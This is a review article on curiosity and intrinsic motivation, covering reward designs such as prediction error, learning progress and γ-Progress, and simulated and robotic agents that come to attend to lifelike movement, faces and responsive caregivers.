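# Intrinsic motivation to learn about other people: curiosity and social drives in humans and machines

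## Curiosity as a reward for learning

Intrinsic motivation to learn about other people is the desire to find out how others think, feel and behave for its own sake, whether or not the knowledge brings food, money or safety. In humans, this desire is called social curiosity. In artificial intelligence, the design question is what built-in reward would lead a machine to study the people around it.

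Researchers disagree about where an interest in other people comes from. Some hold that a learner rewarded for improving its predictions will become interested in people without a separate social drive, because people offer so much to learn. Others hold that humans do have separate social drives, such as pleasure in others' approval, and that a machine would need something similar. The evidence comes from studies of robots, simulated agents, infants, children, chimpanzees, adults playing a game, and chatbots trained to learn about their users.

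In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. Over many trials it adjusts its choices to maximize the total reward it expects in future, usually counting distant rewards less than near ones. The designer chooses what to reward, and the learner has to discover how to obtain it. This is difficult when rewards are rare. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot whose engineer wants it to push a ball that is out of reach. The robot can move the ball only by using a joystick to steer a toy crane into it. Nearly every random arm movement earns zero reward, so the robot has nothing to improve on. When the experimenters let the robot set its own goals and practise those at which it was improving fastest,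 it progressed from moving its hand to using the joystick and then the crane, and reached the ball within a few hours.

That practice ran on intrinsic reward, which the learner computes itself, for instance from how its predictions change, rather than receiving it for completing an outside task. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, splits a robot's reward into an external and an intrinsic part. In the simplest case, the robot maximises their sum, using the same learning algorithm for both. Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn that "intrinsic" does not just mean "internal". A child who does homework to get a dream job later has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. A child who does it because the problems are fun is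 intrinsically motivated. Oudeyer and Kaplan's own definition is narrower still, counting an activity as intrinsically motivating only if its interest depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information is about. This includes a taste for surprise but not a taste for food. It would also exclude a built-in pleasure in seeing faces, because that depends on the stimulus being a face.

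A world model is the part of a learner that predicts what will happen next. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes it as a module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions, such as what the learner will see next given its current view and movement. The prediction error is the difference between what the learner expected to observe and what it observed. If other agents are present, the model also has to predict their behaviour. Such a model has no built-in distinction between people and objects such as balls or curtains, and the dispute about curiosity is largely about whether it needs one.

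### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model. In work from 1990, he first turned this into a reward by making the reward proportional to the learner's prediction error. The learner therefore seeks out situations in which its model fails, and the model improves by training on them. As the error shrinks, so does the reward, and the learner, "bored", moves on to something it cannot yet predict.

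Rewarding prediction error works as long as the model can learn to avoid every error, an assumption Schmidhuber later called optimistic. Some events are random, and others are too complicated for the particular predictor. In both cases the error stays high and the learner keeps earning reward, so it tends to fixate on things it can't predict, such as static on a television. This is called the white-noise problem. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, imagine a robot that finds it rewarding to run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys classical mechanics, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it, so each collision produces a new error.

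Schmidhuber's remedy in the 1991 paper was to reward the learner for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. He added a second module that learns to estimate how large the world model's error will be in a given situation. After each observation both modules adjust, and the reward is the amount by which the estimated error falls. With static, the estimate soon settles at a high value, so there is no further reward.

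In the accompanying experiment, an agent explored a two-dimensional world of 100 states, which reacted to it partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error in predicting the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could improve. The experiment compared this agent only with random exploration, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement rather than error.

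Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A learner that predicts its observations well can store them in fewer bits, because it only needs to record its mistakes. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) therefore sets the reward at the number of bits the learner saves when it finds a better way to encode its past. The learner finds both a dark room, which is perfectly compressible, and white noise, which is incompressible, boring because further study doesn't shorten its encoding of either.

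In the same paper, Schmidhuber applies the theory to faces. A learner that has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode only how each new face differs from it. A face close to the prototype takes few bits to encode, which Schmidhuber equates with beauty. He distinguishes this from interest, which is the rate at which the number of bits is still falling. A face stays interesting while the observer is discovering new regularities in it, and then becomes boring even to someone who finds it beautiful. Little in the theory is specific to people.

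Oudeyer and Kaplan use the term learning progress for the rate at which prediction error falls in an activity. It is zero both for what the learner has mastered and for what it cannot learn. Rewarding learning progress doesn't require an engineer to choose a target level of error. The alternative is a reward that peaks at some medium error, based on psychologists' long-standing suggestion that people prefer a middle level of novelty. The engineer would then have to choose the level, and one level may not suit every activity. More seriously, a learner that guesses coin tosses will always be wrong half the time, so a reward that peaks at an error of one half would keep it guessing them even though it cannot improve.

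Rewarding a drop in prediction error requires care in choosing which errors to compare. Suppose a robot tries and fails to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind, then turns to a white wall and correctly predicts that it will stay white. The robot's average error drops sharply. If the reward compares the last minute with the minute before, the robot receives a large reward despite having learned nothing. Oudeyer and Kaplan call the naive version of the measure nonsense for this reason.

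Schmidhuber's method avoids the trap, since it compares the learner's expected error in one and the same situation before and after an update. Oudeyer and colleagues object that a single before-and-after comparison is at the mercy of chance fluctuations, and that it fails for learners that memorise in one go. The second objection is serious. A learner that stores each observation whole can "predict" a patch of static perfectly the moment after seeing it, and would collect a reward for every patch. Their alternative is to sort experience into kinds of situation and to average over many predictions within each kind:

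reward = earlier mean error − recent mean error, both in the same kind of situation

For a kind of situation R at time t, the reward is r(t) = ⟨E_R(t − θ)⟩ − ⟨E_R(t)⟩, where E_R is the prediction error, the angle brackets stand for an average over a run of recent predictions, and θ is how far back the comparison reaches. The reward is negative when the learner gets worse at predicting. A robot must also work out for itself which situations belong together, and Oudeyer's group left this to the algorithm.

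### A ball, some leaves and a playful adult

Suppose a learner is in a garden with a ball that lies still, a bush whose leaves rustle in the wind, and an adult who wants to play. A reward for prediction error equals the learner's recent error, and a reward for learning progress equals its earlier error minus its recent error. The numbers below are invented.

| What the learner watches | Earlier mean error | Recent mean error | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward |
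|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still ball | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Rustling leaves | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Playful adult, at first | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| The same adult, later | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A learner rewarded for prediction error watches the leaves. It does so even at the start, when the adult is nearly as unpredictable, and more so later, when the adult has become easy to predict. A learner rewarded for progress watches the adult, because doing so earns a reward of 0.25, while watching the ball or the leaves earns nothing. It prefers the adult because the adult is hard to predict at first but becomes easier, even though no part of its reward refers to adults.

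Later, playing with the adult gives the learner a reward of 0.01. That is still more than the ball or the leaves give, but any new toy on which the learner's error falls from 0.60 to 0.50 would give ten times as much. If each period serves as the "earlier" one for the next, the rewards add up to the error at the start minus the error at the end, here 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66. The learner can't get more than this total from the game by staying longer.

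A new game could renew the learner's interest, because the adult's behaviour becomes hard to predict again and there is something to learn. If the learner treats the new game as the same kind of situation as the old one, its prediction error jumps, and its reward is negative until its predictions start to improve. It avoids this penalty if it tracks its error on the new game separately. A learner with a weak model may make no more progress in predicting a complicated person than in predicting a rustling bush. Whether a progress-driven learner stays interested in a person therefore depends on how much new behaviour the person shows, how much of it the learner's model can capture, and how finely the learner categorises what it sees.

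In a 2017 essay for Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, Schmidhuber expected some future AIs to stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", and most of them to be more interested in what robots can do in space. The quoted condition suggests that curiosity alone may not keep a machine attentive to humans once it understands them.

### Four explanations of an interest in people

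A learner, whether animal or machine, might keep turning to people for at least four reasons. What should happen when circumstances change depends on the reason.

The garden example illustrates the general-curiosity account, in which learners take an interest in people because learning itself is rewarding. Oudeyer defends a modest version of this account in *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking in the self-organization of cognitive development*. He observes that psychologists and modellers typically assume a special motive behind early vocal play and communication, and suggests that general exploration might explain at least part of this behaviour. There is some reason to expect people to attract more of a learner's attention than most other things do. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, a survey by Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), describes social interactions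 as more ambiguous and complex than other situations, and therefore more likely to arouse curiosity. But leaves are complex too, and complexity is rewarding only where the learner can reduce its errors. In the robot experiment with the joystick and the crane, the learner could not control another robot moving nearby. Because the reward was for progress in control, the other robot was only a distraction. The account therefore predicts that a learner will turn away from people whenever it can learn faster from an object.

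Curiosity might instead be directed at people from the start. Evolution may have tuned humans this way, and a designer could do the same to a machine by rewarding better predictions only when they are about people, or by rewarding those predictions more. If the reward for learning about the adult in the garden were doubled, progress of 0.10 on the adult would earn 0.20 and beat progress of 0.15 on a puzzle. A preference for people over equally learnable objects would be a sign of this bias. The reward is still for knowledge, though, so it still runs out as learning slows. Once progress on the adult falls to 0.01, the doubled reward is only 0.02. Such a learner should lose interest in a person it knows well and look for another.

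Interest in people can also be instrumental, when knowing about them helps with some other goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child who loves tennis and does not much like cycling, but has to ride a bicycle to reach the court. Similarly, a salesman might study a customer, or a poker player an opponent, with great care but no curiosity. A machine with no intrinsic reward could also study people if its external task depended on predicting them. This interest lasts only as long as the knowledge is useful, so one can test for it by making the knowledge useless and seeing whether the learner still looks.

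The last candidate is a social drive, a built-in reward whose trigger involves other people and is something other than gaining knowledge. Approval is the usual example. Schmidhuber allows for this when he remarks that some artists crave praise from others on top of the satisfaction of making something new, and he keeps the two kinds of reward apart. A learner with such a drive will come to know people as a by-product, since it is hard to please someone without some idea of what they like. In that respect the drive resembles instrumental interest, and the two can operate together, as when a new employee studies the boss in order to be liked. But the final goal of a social drive is itself social, so it can keep a learner engaged with someone, such as an old friend, who no longer offers any learning progress.

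These explanations do not exclude one another. Oudeyer and Kaplan note that a child may do a piece of homework partly for the grade and partly for the pleasure of learning, and the same mixture must be common in dealings with people. Observing that a learner watches a person therefore tells us very little about why. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary how learnable the person is, whether the knowledge has a practical benefit, whether an equally learnable object is available, or how long the encounter lasts.

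A child who watches her father open a jar may be learning about jars or about her father, and her gaze may look the same in both cases, so a study has to establish which it is. People are an excellent source of knowledge about other things. Oudeyer notes that an infant can get the idea of standing up or climbing on a chair from others, though not the pattern of muscle activity it takes, which nobody can see from outside. A learner with a general reward for progress has good reason to seek out people for this knowledge alone, and it could become very capable without knowing what anyone around it wants. Researchers can tell the two kinds of learning apart by checking which of the learner's predictions improved. If the child can now open jars, she has learned from her father, whereas being able to tell when he is about to give up and fetch a knife shows that she has learned about him.

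## A simulated agent that chose to watch lifelike movement

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) simulated a scene much like the garden with its ball, leaves and playful adult. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, they put a curious agent in a virtual room and let it choose what to look at. They wanted to know whether a reward for learning progress would draw it to things that move like living creatures, even without a built-in preference for them. Sano, De Freitas and colleagues (2020) present much of the same work to cognitive scientists in *Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents*.

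The agent stays in the middle of the room. At each step it either holds still or rotates left or right by 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees. The room has four quadrants, each containing a few ordinary objects, such as a teddy bear or a surfboard, and one or two plain spheres that move according to a script. The agent never sees the spheres of more than one quadrant at a time, so watching one quadrant leaves less time to learn about the others. The spheres have no faces or limbs, and none looks more alive than another.

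Three of the scripts imitate inanimate things. A static sphere stays put, a periodic sphere goes back and forth between two points, and a noise sphere takes every step in a random direction. The other four imitate living things:

- **Reaching:** a sphere visits the objects in its quadrant one after another. The objects shift from time to time, so the agent has to know where they are now to predict the sphere's path.
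- **Chasing:** one sphere pursues another, which escapes to a different part of the quadrant when it gets too close to the edge.
- **Peekaboo:** a sphere hides behind an object when the agent stares at it, peeks out if the agent keeps staring, and returns to the open once the agent looks away.
- **Mimicry:** one sphere moves at random, and a second mirrors its path after a delay.

Each of the four lifelike scripts has a regular version and a noisier one. In the noisier version of reaching, for example, the sphere picks its next object at random but heads straight for it. Kim and colleagues ran every version in two rooms. The "mixture" room held one static, one periodic, one random and one lifelike quadrant, and the "noise" room held three random quadrants and one lifelike one.

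### Comparing the model with its own past

The agent's world model uses the recent positions of the spheres and the agent's own movements to predict where the spheres will be over the next few steps. Its loss, L, measures prediction error. It adds up the distances between the predicted and actual positions of the spheres in view, plus a penalty for wrongly predicting which spheres will be in view.

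Kim and colleagues call their reward γ-Progress. The agent keeps two copies of the world model. The current copy trains on the agent's observations in the usual way, while the old copy trails behind it. After each training update, the old copy moves a small step towards the current one:

θ_old ← γ θ_old + (1 − γ) θ_new

Here θ stands for a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995 throughout, so the old copy covers one two-thousandth of the remaining distance at each update. This makes it an average of past models in which recent ones count for more, with a mean age of about 2,000 updates. Since the agent trained ten times for every 40 steps it took in the room, the comparison reaches back roughly 8,000 steps. Both copies then predict the same stretch of observations, and the agent earns the difference between their losses:

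reward = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

Sano and colleagues print this formula once with the two terms reversed, which would reward the agent for getting worse at prediction. The caption to their diagram has the correct order. Kim and colleagues also reverse the terms in one place, but they call the result a cost, so minimising it maximises the reward.

The difference is close to zero for a static sphere, which the two copies soon predict perfectly, and for a random one, which neither can predict. With a periodic sphere, the current copy predicts better for a short while, until the old copy catches up. A chase takes longer to learn, so the current copy stays ahead for longer and the agent keeps receiving reward.

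Both copies predict the same event, so an easily predicted view lowers both losses together, and the agent gets no reward for turning from a fluttering leaf to a white wall. Unlike the method of Oudeyer's group, γ-Progress therefore doesn't need to sort experience into kinds of situation. It also gives no reward for memorising static, because the agent calculates the reward for a new observation before either copy has trained on it.

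A more obvious way to measure progress is to compare the current model with the model exactly δ updates ago, but the agent must then store every model in between. Kim and colleagues found it impractical to store more than three networks of this size, so they used a lag of one update, which hardly changes a network. If the agent's error on a chase falls by 0.4 over 2,000 updates, for example, the average improvement per update is only 0.0002, and chance variation between batches of training data can easily be larger than that. An agent with so short a memory tends to give up on patterns that take a long time to learn. If the memory is too long, the agent keeps getting rewarded for improvement that is already over. γ-Progress needs only one extra copy of the model however far back it reaches, so the designer can choose the length freely. Any γ between 0.9995 and 0.9999 gave similar results.

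### What each reward led the agent to watch

Kim and colleagues compared γ-Progress with fixed-lag progress, an agent that turned at random, and three rewards that other researchers had used to make agents explore. The first was plain prediction error. The second, random network distillation, measures novelty. The agent trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network whose random weights never change, and it gets more reward where the copy is poor, which is usually where the situation is unfamiliar. The third was model disagreement, in which the agent trains several world models (three in this study) and gets more reward where their predictions differ.

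Under γ-Progress, the agent paid strong attention to the lifelike spheres in all seven behaviours counted, which exclude one of the eight versions. For the regular reaching script, a regression over 371 runs estimated the ratio of time spent on the lifelike sphere to time spent on a random one at about 0.8 when the agent turned at random, 3.0 under γ-Progress and close to zero under prediction error.

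The other rewards failed in two ways. Kim and colleagues call an agent indifferent if its attention ratio in the mixture room was within two standard deviations of that of an agent that turned at random. They call it fixated on noise if its ratio in the noise room was more than two standard deviations below the random agent's. The table gives the number of scripts, out of eight, on which each failure occurred, and the world model's accuracy at the end of training as a multiple of the random agent's.

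| Reward | Accuracy, mixture room | Accuracy, noise room | Indifferent | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-lag progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 7 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 | 4 |
| Model disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 | 7 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 | 8 |
| Random turning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 | 0 |

Prediction error led to the white-noise problem every time. Random network distillation often did too, because a randomly moving sphere turns up in the widest range of positions and so stays unfamiliar the longest. The failure of model disagreement is more surprising, because it is partly meant to avoid this problem. Several models trained on random motion should in theory settle on the same average prediction and stop disagreeing, but the three networks never did, so the agent kept earning a reward for watching the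 random spheres. In the noise room, these three agents learned less about the lifelike sphere than an agent that turned at random.

The accuracy figures are less reliable than they look. The standard error on the 7.83 is 3.57, and Kim and colleagues plot their performance results from the best five of ten runs, which makes every method look better than it was. γ-Progress also did not reach the best final accuracy on two of the eight scripts in the mixture room. The attention results are more convincing because the rewards differ so consistently in what they led the agent to watch.

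### Why the interest faded

The agent's attention to the lifelike sphere typically rose early in training and then fell. Kim and colleagues describe the agent as "losing interest" once its predictions were accurate. The formula makes this unavoidable, because when the current copy stops improving, the old copy catches up and the reward goes to zero.

Kim and colleagues tried to forecast from the first part of a run whether the agent would end up predicting well, moderately or poorly. For most of the training period, what the agent had looked at was a better guide than how well it had predicted so far. What the agent looks at depends on which reward it is following, and that reward largely determines what it learns. Kim and colleagues speculate that differences in curiosity might similarly contribute to autism, and that a child's early gaze could help doctors diagnose it sooner, but they tested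 only simulated agents.

The reward from γ-Progress also faded in a later attempt to model animals. When experimenters hold a young zebrafish's head still, so that swimming no longer changes what it sees, the fish alternates between struggling and giving up. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*. Under γ-Progress and the other standard curiosity rewards, the simulated fish became either always active or always passive, because the reward for any repeated behaviour wore off. Keller and colleagues replaced the trailing copy with a model that had learned how swimming normally works and was then frozen. Their reward depends on how far the current model's disagreement with the frozen one is above or below its recent average. Because the frozen model doesn't keep learning, the reward doesn't run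 out, and these fish kept switching between activity and rest as real ones do.

A designer who wanted an agent to stay interested in people might borrow the idea of a fixed point of comparison, but doing so would change the agent's goal. The zebrafish reward is for moving between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so an agent could get it by repeatedly returning to a person without learning anything new.

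It is also unclear whether γ-Progress drives exploration in animals. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies on 20 intrinsic rewards, including γ-Progress, and compared them with real flies. The simulated flies best matched the real flies' turning and brain activity when they were rewarded for developing distinct habits, each recognisable from what the fly senses while following it. The flies were alone, so the comparison does not show what draws one animal's attention to another.

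### Lifelike agents or learnable patterns

Sano and colleagues suggest, based on their experiments in a simulated room, that attention to living things may come from a more general curiosity. Many psychologists instead suppose that the brain has a built-in module for detecting living things. How much the experiments support the curiosity explanation depends on what the agent started with and what it had to choose between.

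The agent had a good deal of help. An oracle, a part of the program with access to the true state of the room, supplied the exact position of every sphere in view, so the agent did not have to interpret images. The experimenters also told the world model which spheres belonged together. It used a separate network for each group, so the chaser and the runner shared one while the periodic sphere had another. The team had first tried a single network for the whole room, but gave it up because it picked up coincidences between unrelated movements and predicted much less well. Sano and colleagues compare the separate networks to theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do from their beliefs and desires, since people also seem to model one individual at a time. If the comparison holds, the experimenters had built part of a social ability into the agent before it began observing the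 spheres.

This help probably matters more for how well the agent predicted than for what it chose to watch. The regression found no significant effect of network type on attention, and agents with a single network also favoured the lifelike spheres under γ-Progress. The oracle's effect is harder to rule out, because every agent had it. A robot with a camera would first have to pick out the moving things and recognise them when they came back into view. Until it could do that, it might struggle to distinguish a chase from noise.

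The choice of alternatives is a more serious problem. In both rooms, only the lifelike quadrant was hard to predict at first and became much easier with study. The static and periodic spheres were too easy to predict, and the random ones were impossible. An agent drawn to life would therefore have behaved the same way as an agent drawn to moderately hard patterns. One could distinguish them by adding something inanimate that is equally hard to learn, such as a marble rolling through a complicated track. If the agent's predictions of the marble improved as fast as its predictions of the chase, it would almost certainly watch the marble just as much, because nothing in γ-Progress refers to life.

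The existing results contain hints of this. Mimicry is arguably the least lifelike of the four scripts, since one sphere moves exactly as the random spheres do and the other repeats its path in mirror image after a delay. Yet in the regression, mimicry raised attention to the lifelike spheres more than any other script. Peekaboo, the only script in which a sphere reacts to the agent, attracted no more attention than reaching. The regression pools all the rewards, so these comparisons provide little evidence about γ-Progress in particular, but they give no sign that the agents paid more attention when a sphere responded to them.

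The agent also learned only a limited amount about other agents. Kim and colleagues moved the objects to new places before testing its predictions of the reaching sphere, so an agent that had only memorised a route would have failed. Predicting this sphere was the closest the agent came to knowing another agent's goal. The spheres had no beliefs to discover, could not change their minds, and never learned anything about the agent.

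The result is still useful for the general-curiosity account because it shows that a reward for learning in general can produce a marked preference for lifelike movement, provided that living things are the best available source of learnable patterns. The account requires only this, and it was not obvious beforehand that a practical measure of learning progress would produce the preference in a room full of distractions. But the preference depends on the room as well as the agent. The experiment also has no bearing on infants' preference for faces, because the spheres had no faces.

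### Faces and hands in a television comedy

An agent rewarded for prediction error may end up looking at people if little else around it moves. Barkan and Gordon (2018), in *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments*, cut ten seasons of the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* into 7,855 short shots at five frames per second. They trained an agent on the first eight seasons and used the last two to choose settings and test it. At each point in the picture, the agent could stay where it was or shift its focus slightly up, down, left or right. Its reward was larger where its prediction of the next frame was less accurate.

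The agent's predictor was a single-layer network, too simple to learn how people move, so it learned to predict that the next frame would look the same as the current one. Its error was then the amount of change in the picture, and in a sitcom most of the change comes from people. Barkan and Gordon compared successive frames in about 100,000 cases where a standard face-detection program had found a face. In all but three, the picture changed more inside the face region than outside it. The agent therefore came to assign high value to faces, and also to hands.

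Barkan and Gordon tested how closely its values tracked faces by using them as a face detector and comparing the results with the standard program's. The detector scored 0.877, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At its best setting, it detected 86% of what the program marked as a face and wrongly flagged 18% of the rest, some of which will have been hands.

The agent's reward was not based on faces, but faces were prominent in the footage. Sitcom makers point the camera at the actors, and Barkan and Gordon then removed shots with much camera movement, as well as captions and subtitles, which also change from frame to frame. If the show had been set in a windy forest, the same agent would probably have watched the leaves. In Kim and colleagues' rooms, where random movement was always available, prediction error led the agent to the random spheres on all eight scripts.

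The sitcom agent's interest in people would also have lasted, because its predictor could not improve and so its error on a moving face never went away. This is the white-noise problem again, though here it happens to keep the agent's attention where a designer might want it. The agent kept looking at people without learning anything about them, so long attention to humans is poor evidence that a machine is coming to understand them. Reward designers also need to check what the machine can predict.

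### Comparisons with what humans watch

Kim and colleagues compared their agent with people in a small pilot. Twelve adults watched ball-shaped robots on a mat while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The robots were static or moved in periodic, random or lifelike patterns. The adults looked mostly at the lifelike robots, and the proportions were similar to those of the γ-Progress agent. Kim and colleagues say the pilot is too limited to decide which reward describes people best. Adults have also had a lifetime to learn that living things matter, so a built-in interest, a learned one or general curiosity would explain their preference about equally well.

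A larger study by members of the same group, *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation* (Martinez, Binder and colleagues, 2023), gives less support to learning progress. In it, 1,800 adults rated how interesting they found short simulated videos of objects colliding, rolling and falling. Of the rewards tested, prediction error matched the ratings best, but its correlation of 0.36 was far below the 0.935 agreement among people's ratings. Adding a count of the collisions improved the match further, so some of the videos' appeal may have come from the amount of activity in them.

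Fixed-lag progress predicted the ratings poorly, even with a lag of 50,000 updates. Its correlation with them kept switching between positive and negative as the model trained. This may be partly because progress depends on how much the learner already knows, and it is hard to say which stage of a network's training corresponds to an adult with decades of experience seeing things fall over. Martinez and colleagues did not test γ-Progress, and their videos contained no agents and no random movement to trap a learner that seeks out errors, so the results don't contradict those from the virtual room. But they do count against assuming that human interest follows learning progress in general.

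*Why We Look Where We Look* (Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models where people look in ordinary scenes, which neither earlier study shows. Its model, like the human eye, sees sharply only near the point it is looking at. After each glance, an image-captioning system describes what the model can make out. The closer this description is to one based on the fully sharp image, the higher the model's reward. Although it was never trained on human eye movements, the model looked at people more than at anything else in 147 test images, as 50 human viewers did. It also favoured text and objects that someone was holding or looking at. A second version, rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about how to describe the image, matched the human viewers at least as well.

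The reward here is for finding out what is in one picture. This is not learning progress, because the describing system doesn't improve as it goes along. It is still a reward for information, and it doesn't refer to people, but an interest in people may have come from the training data. Murlidaran and colleagues chose training images that show complex social activity, and a system that has learned to describe pictures from human examples will have learned that pictures are usually about people.

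Even so, the model looked at people less often than the human viewers did, and when it looked at a person it looked more at the body, whereas humans looked more at the face. The same differences appeared in eye-movement records from 6,720 people aged 5 to 72. When Murlidaran and colleagues also had the model judge people's age, gender and emotion, it looked at people about as often as humans do, but still less often at their faces. They attribute some of the shortfall to the model's poor face recognition and simplified peripheral vision. They also suggest that people looking at a scene want to know who is in it and how those people feel, as well as what is going on.

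## Agents whose partners respond to them

The agent in Kim and colleagues' virtual room could choose which spheres to watch, but its actions did not affect how they moved, except in peekaboo. People react to what a learner does, and the degree to which a partner's behaviour depends on the learner's actions is called contingency. A learner with a responsive partner can make new things happen instead of waiting for them, so a learner driven by general curiosity might find people more rewarding than anything else nearby.

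Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, tested this idea with a virtual infant and a virtual caregiver in a closed room with a pink ball and a green ball. The infant can turn, move forwards or backwards, and swing its arms, which can hit the balls. It receives the exact positions and speeds of whatever is within a 120-degree field in front of it, rather than an image. Its world model also estimates where things are when they are out of sight.

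The caregiver follows a fixed script. At the start of each episode of 200 simulated seconds, it watches the infant and waits for it to point. To point, the infant has to face something and hold one arm straight out for half a second. If the infant points at the caregiver, the caregiver plays hide and seek by moving behind the infant, waiting until the infant looks its way, and then moving behind it again. If the infant points at the pink ball, the caregiver fetches the ball, waits for the infant to look, and rolls it to the infant. If the infant points at the green ball, the caregiver repeatedly throws that ball around the room, whether or not the infant is watching. If the infant never points, the caregiver stands and looks at it until the episode ends.

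Doyle and colleagues gave the infant one of five general intrinsic rewards, and no reward for pointing, playing or looking at the caregiver. The two that worked best were random network distillation, which rewards novelty, and model disagreement, which rewards uncertainty, here measured across ten small networks. The other three were prediction error, fixed-lag progress and γ-Progress. They ran each reward three times and trained each infant for 20 million steps, or about 10,000 episodes.

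The first four columns of the table show the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game. The last column shows how evenly the infant used the room, where 100 means it spent equal time everywhere.

| Reward | Hide and seek | Rolling | Chasing | Any game | Use of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 | 87 |
| Uncertainty | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 | 93 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 | 45 |
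| Fixed-lag progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 | 40 |
| Random actions | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 | 5 |
| γ-Progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 38 |

When rewarded for novelty or uncertainty, the infant got the caregiver to play in about nine out of ten episodes, and its interest lasted through training. The infant rewarded for novelty kept a fairly stable mix of games, while the preferences of the one rewarded for uncertainty shifted from one game to another.

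The infant agent rewarded for prediction error often got the caregiver to roll it the ball, but then spent most of its time batting the ball back and forth between its own arms. Its world model never learned to predict the result, so the batting kept producing reward. Doyle and colleagues treat this as a case of the white-noise problem.

This ranking is almost the reverse of the one in Kim and colleagues' room, where γ-Progress did best and the rewards for novelty and disagreement often led the agent to watch random movement. This is partly because the infant's room contained no randomly moving object to get stuck on. The spheres in the earlier room were also moving from the start, so that agent only had to look, whereas the caregiver does nothing worth learning until the infant points. But the gesture can't have been very hard to find, since random actions set off a game in 39% of episodes.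 γ-Progress set one off in only 14%, presumably because the infant settled into some other activity that brought small, steady improvements. Doyle and colleagues do not establish which activity.

It is less clear that the successful infants were interested in the caregiver. Hide and seek is the only game without a ball, and the novelty infant started it half as often as an infant acting at random. The uncertainty infant started it in 38% of episodes, against 30% by chance. The big increases were in the two ball games. Only one game can run per episode, so more rolling and chasing leaves fewer episodes for hide and seek. Still, the results fit an infant that had learned to use the caregiver to make balls move as well as they fit one drawn to the caregiver itself.

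### How much the caregiver's attention helped

To test what the infants had learned, Doyle and colleagues sampled 2,000 short stretches of experience from each one and had the other infants' world models predict ten steps ahead. The models of the novelty and uncertainty infants made significantly smaller errors than those of the random, prediction-error and γ-Progress infants. The fixed-lag progress infant's model also predicted well, although that infant had started far fewer games, so learning a good model did not require playing a lot with the caregiver.

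In a second experiment, the team varied how likely the caregiver was to respond to pointing. At the start of each episode, the program randomly decided whether the caregiver would respond to pointing at all. The probability that it would was 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and stayed fixed throughout an infant's training. All these infants had the uncertainty reward and trained for 10 million steps. The team then tested them on experience gathered by infants with very attentive caregivers (95% or 99%) and by infants with very inattentive ones (1% or 5%), and measured the errors separately for the caregiver, each ball and the infant's own body.

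The more attentive an infant's caregiver had been, the better the infant's model predicted the caregiver and both balls in experience from attentive homes. On experience from inattentive homes, the same models predicted the caregiver and balls slightly worse, but this loss was small compared with the gain. Infants with inattentive caregivers had turned their attention to their own bodies. Their experience contained arm and body movements that were harder to predict, and the models from inattentive homes predicted these movements better. Both patterns appeared in both halves of training.

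However, the experiment varied both the caregiver's responsiveness and the amount of activity the infant saw. A caregiver that ignored the infant also stood still, so infants with attentive caregivers saw much more throwing, rolling and hiding. They might have learned just as much from a caregiver that played the same games at times unrelated to what the infant did. One could check by recording the games that one infant sets off and replaying them to another. If the second infant learned equally well, the caregiver's responsiveness helped only because it produced more activity. Without that comparison, the result supports the weaker claim that a curious learner benefits from a partner who does interesting things when prompted.

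Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity without a special module or a social reward, and they have shown this for the room they tested. They also find the success of the novelty reward surprising, because it suggests that social behaviour may not need anything as complex as a world model. This goes slightly too far, because each of their infants chose its actions using the internal state of a world model, even when the reward did not use that model. The experimenters had also decided in advance that pointing would set off activity in the room. If the caregiver had been unresponsive and a machine in the room responsive, an infant would have learned to operate the machine instead.

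### From curiosity about the body to curiosity about people

Goren Gordon, who worked on the sitcom study, argues in *Social behaviour as an emergent property of embodied curiosity* (2019) that curiosity "may be the progenitor of many social behaviours", provided that a social environment satisfies it. A robot with a body and a drive to learn as much as possible would start with what is nearest and easiest, such as how its own movements change what it senses. As it mastered each thing it would move on to the next, and in a world full of people the later things to learn are social. Gordon describes robots whose behaviour develops in a sequence like that of human babies, ending with detecting faces, following them, and making expressions that attract attention.

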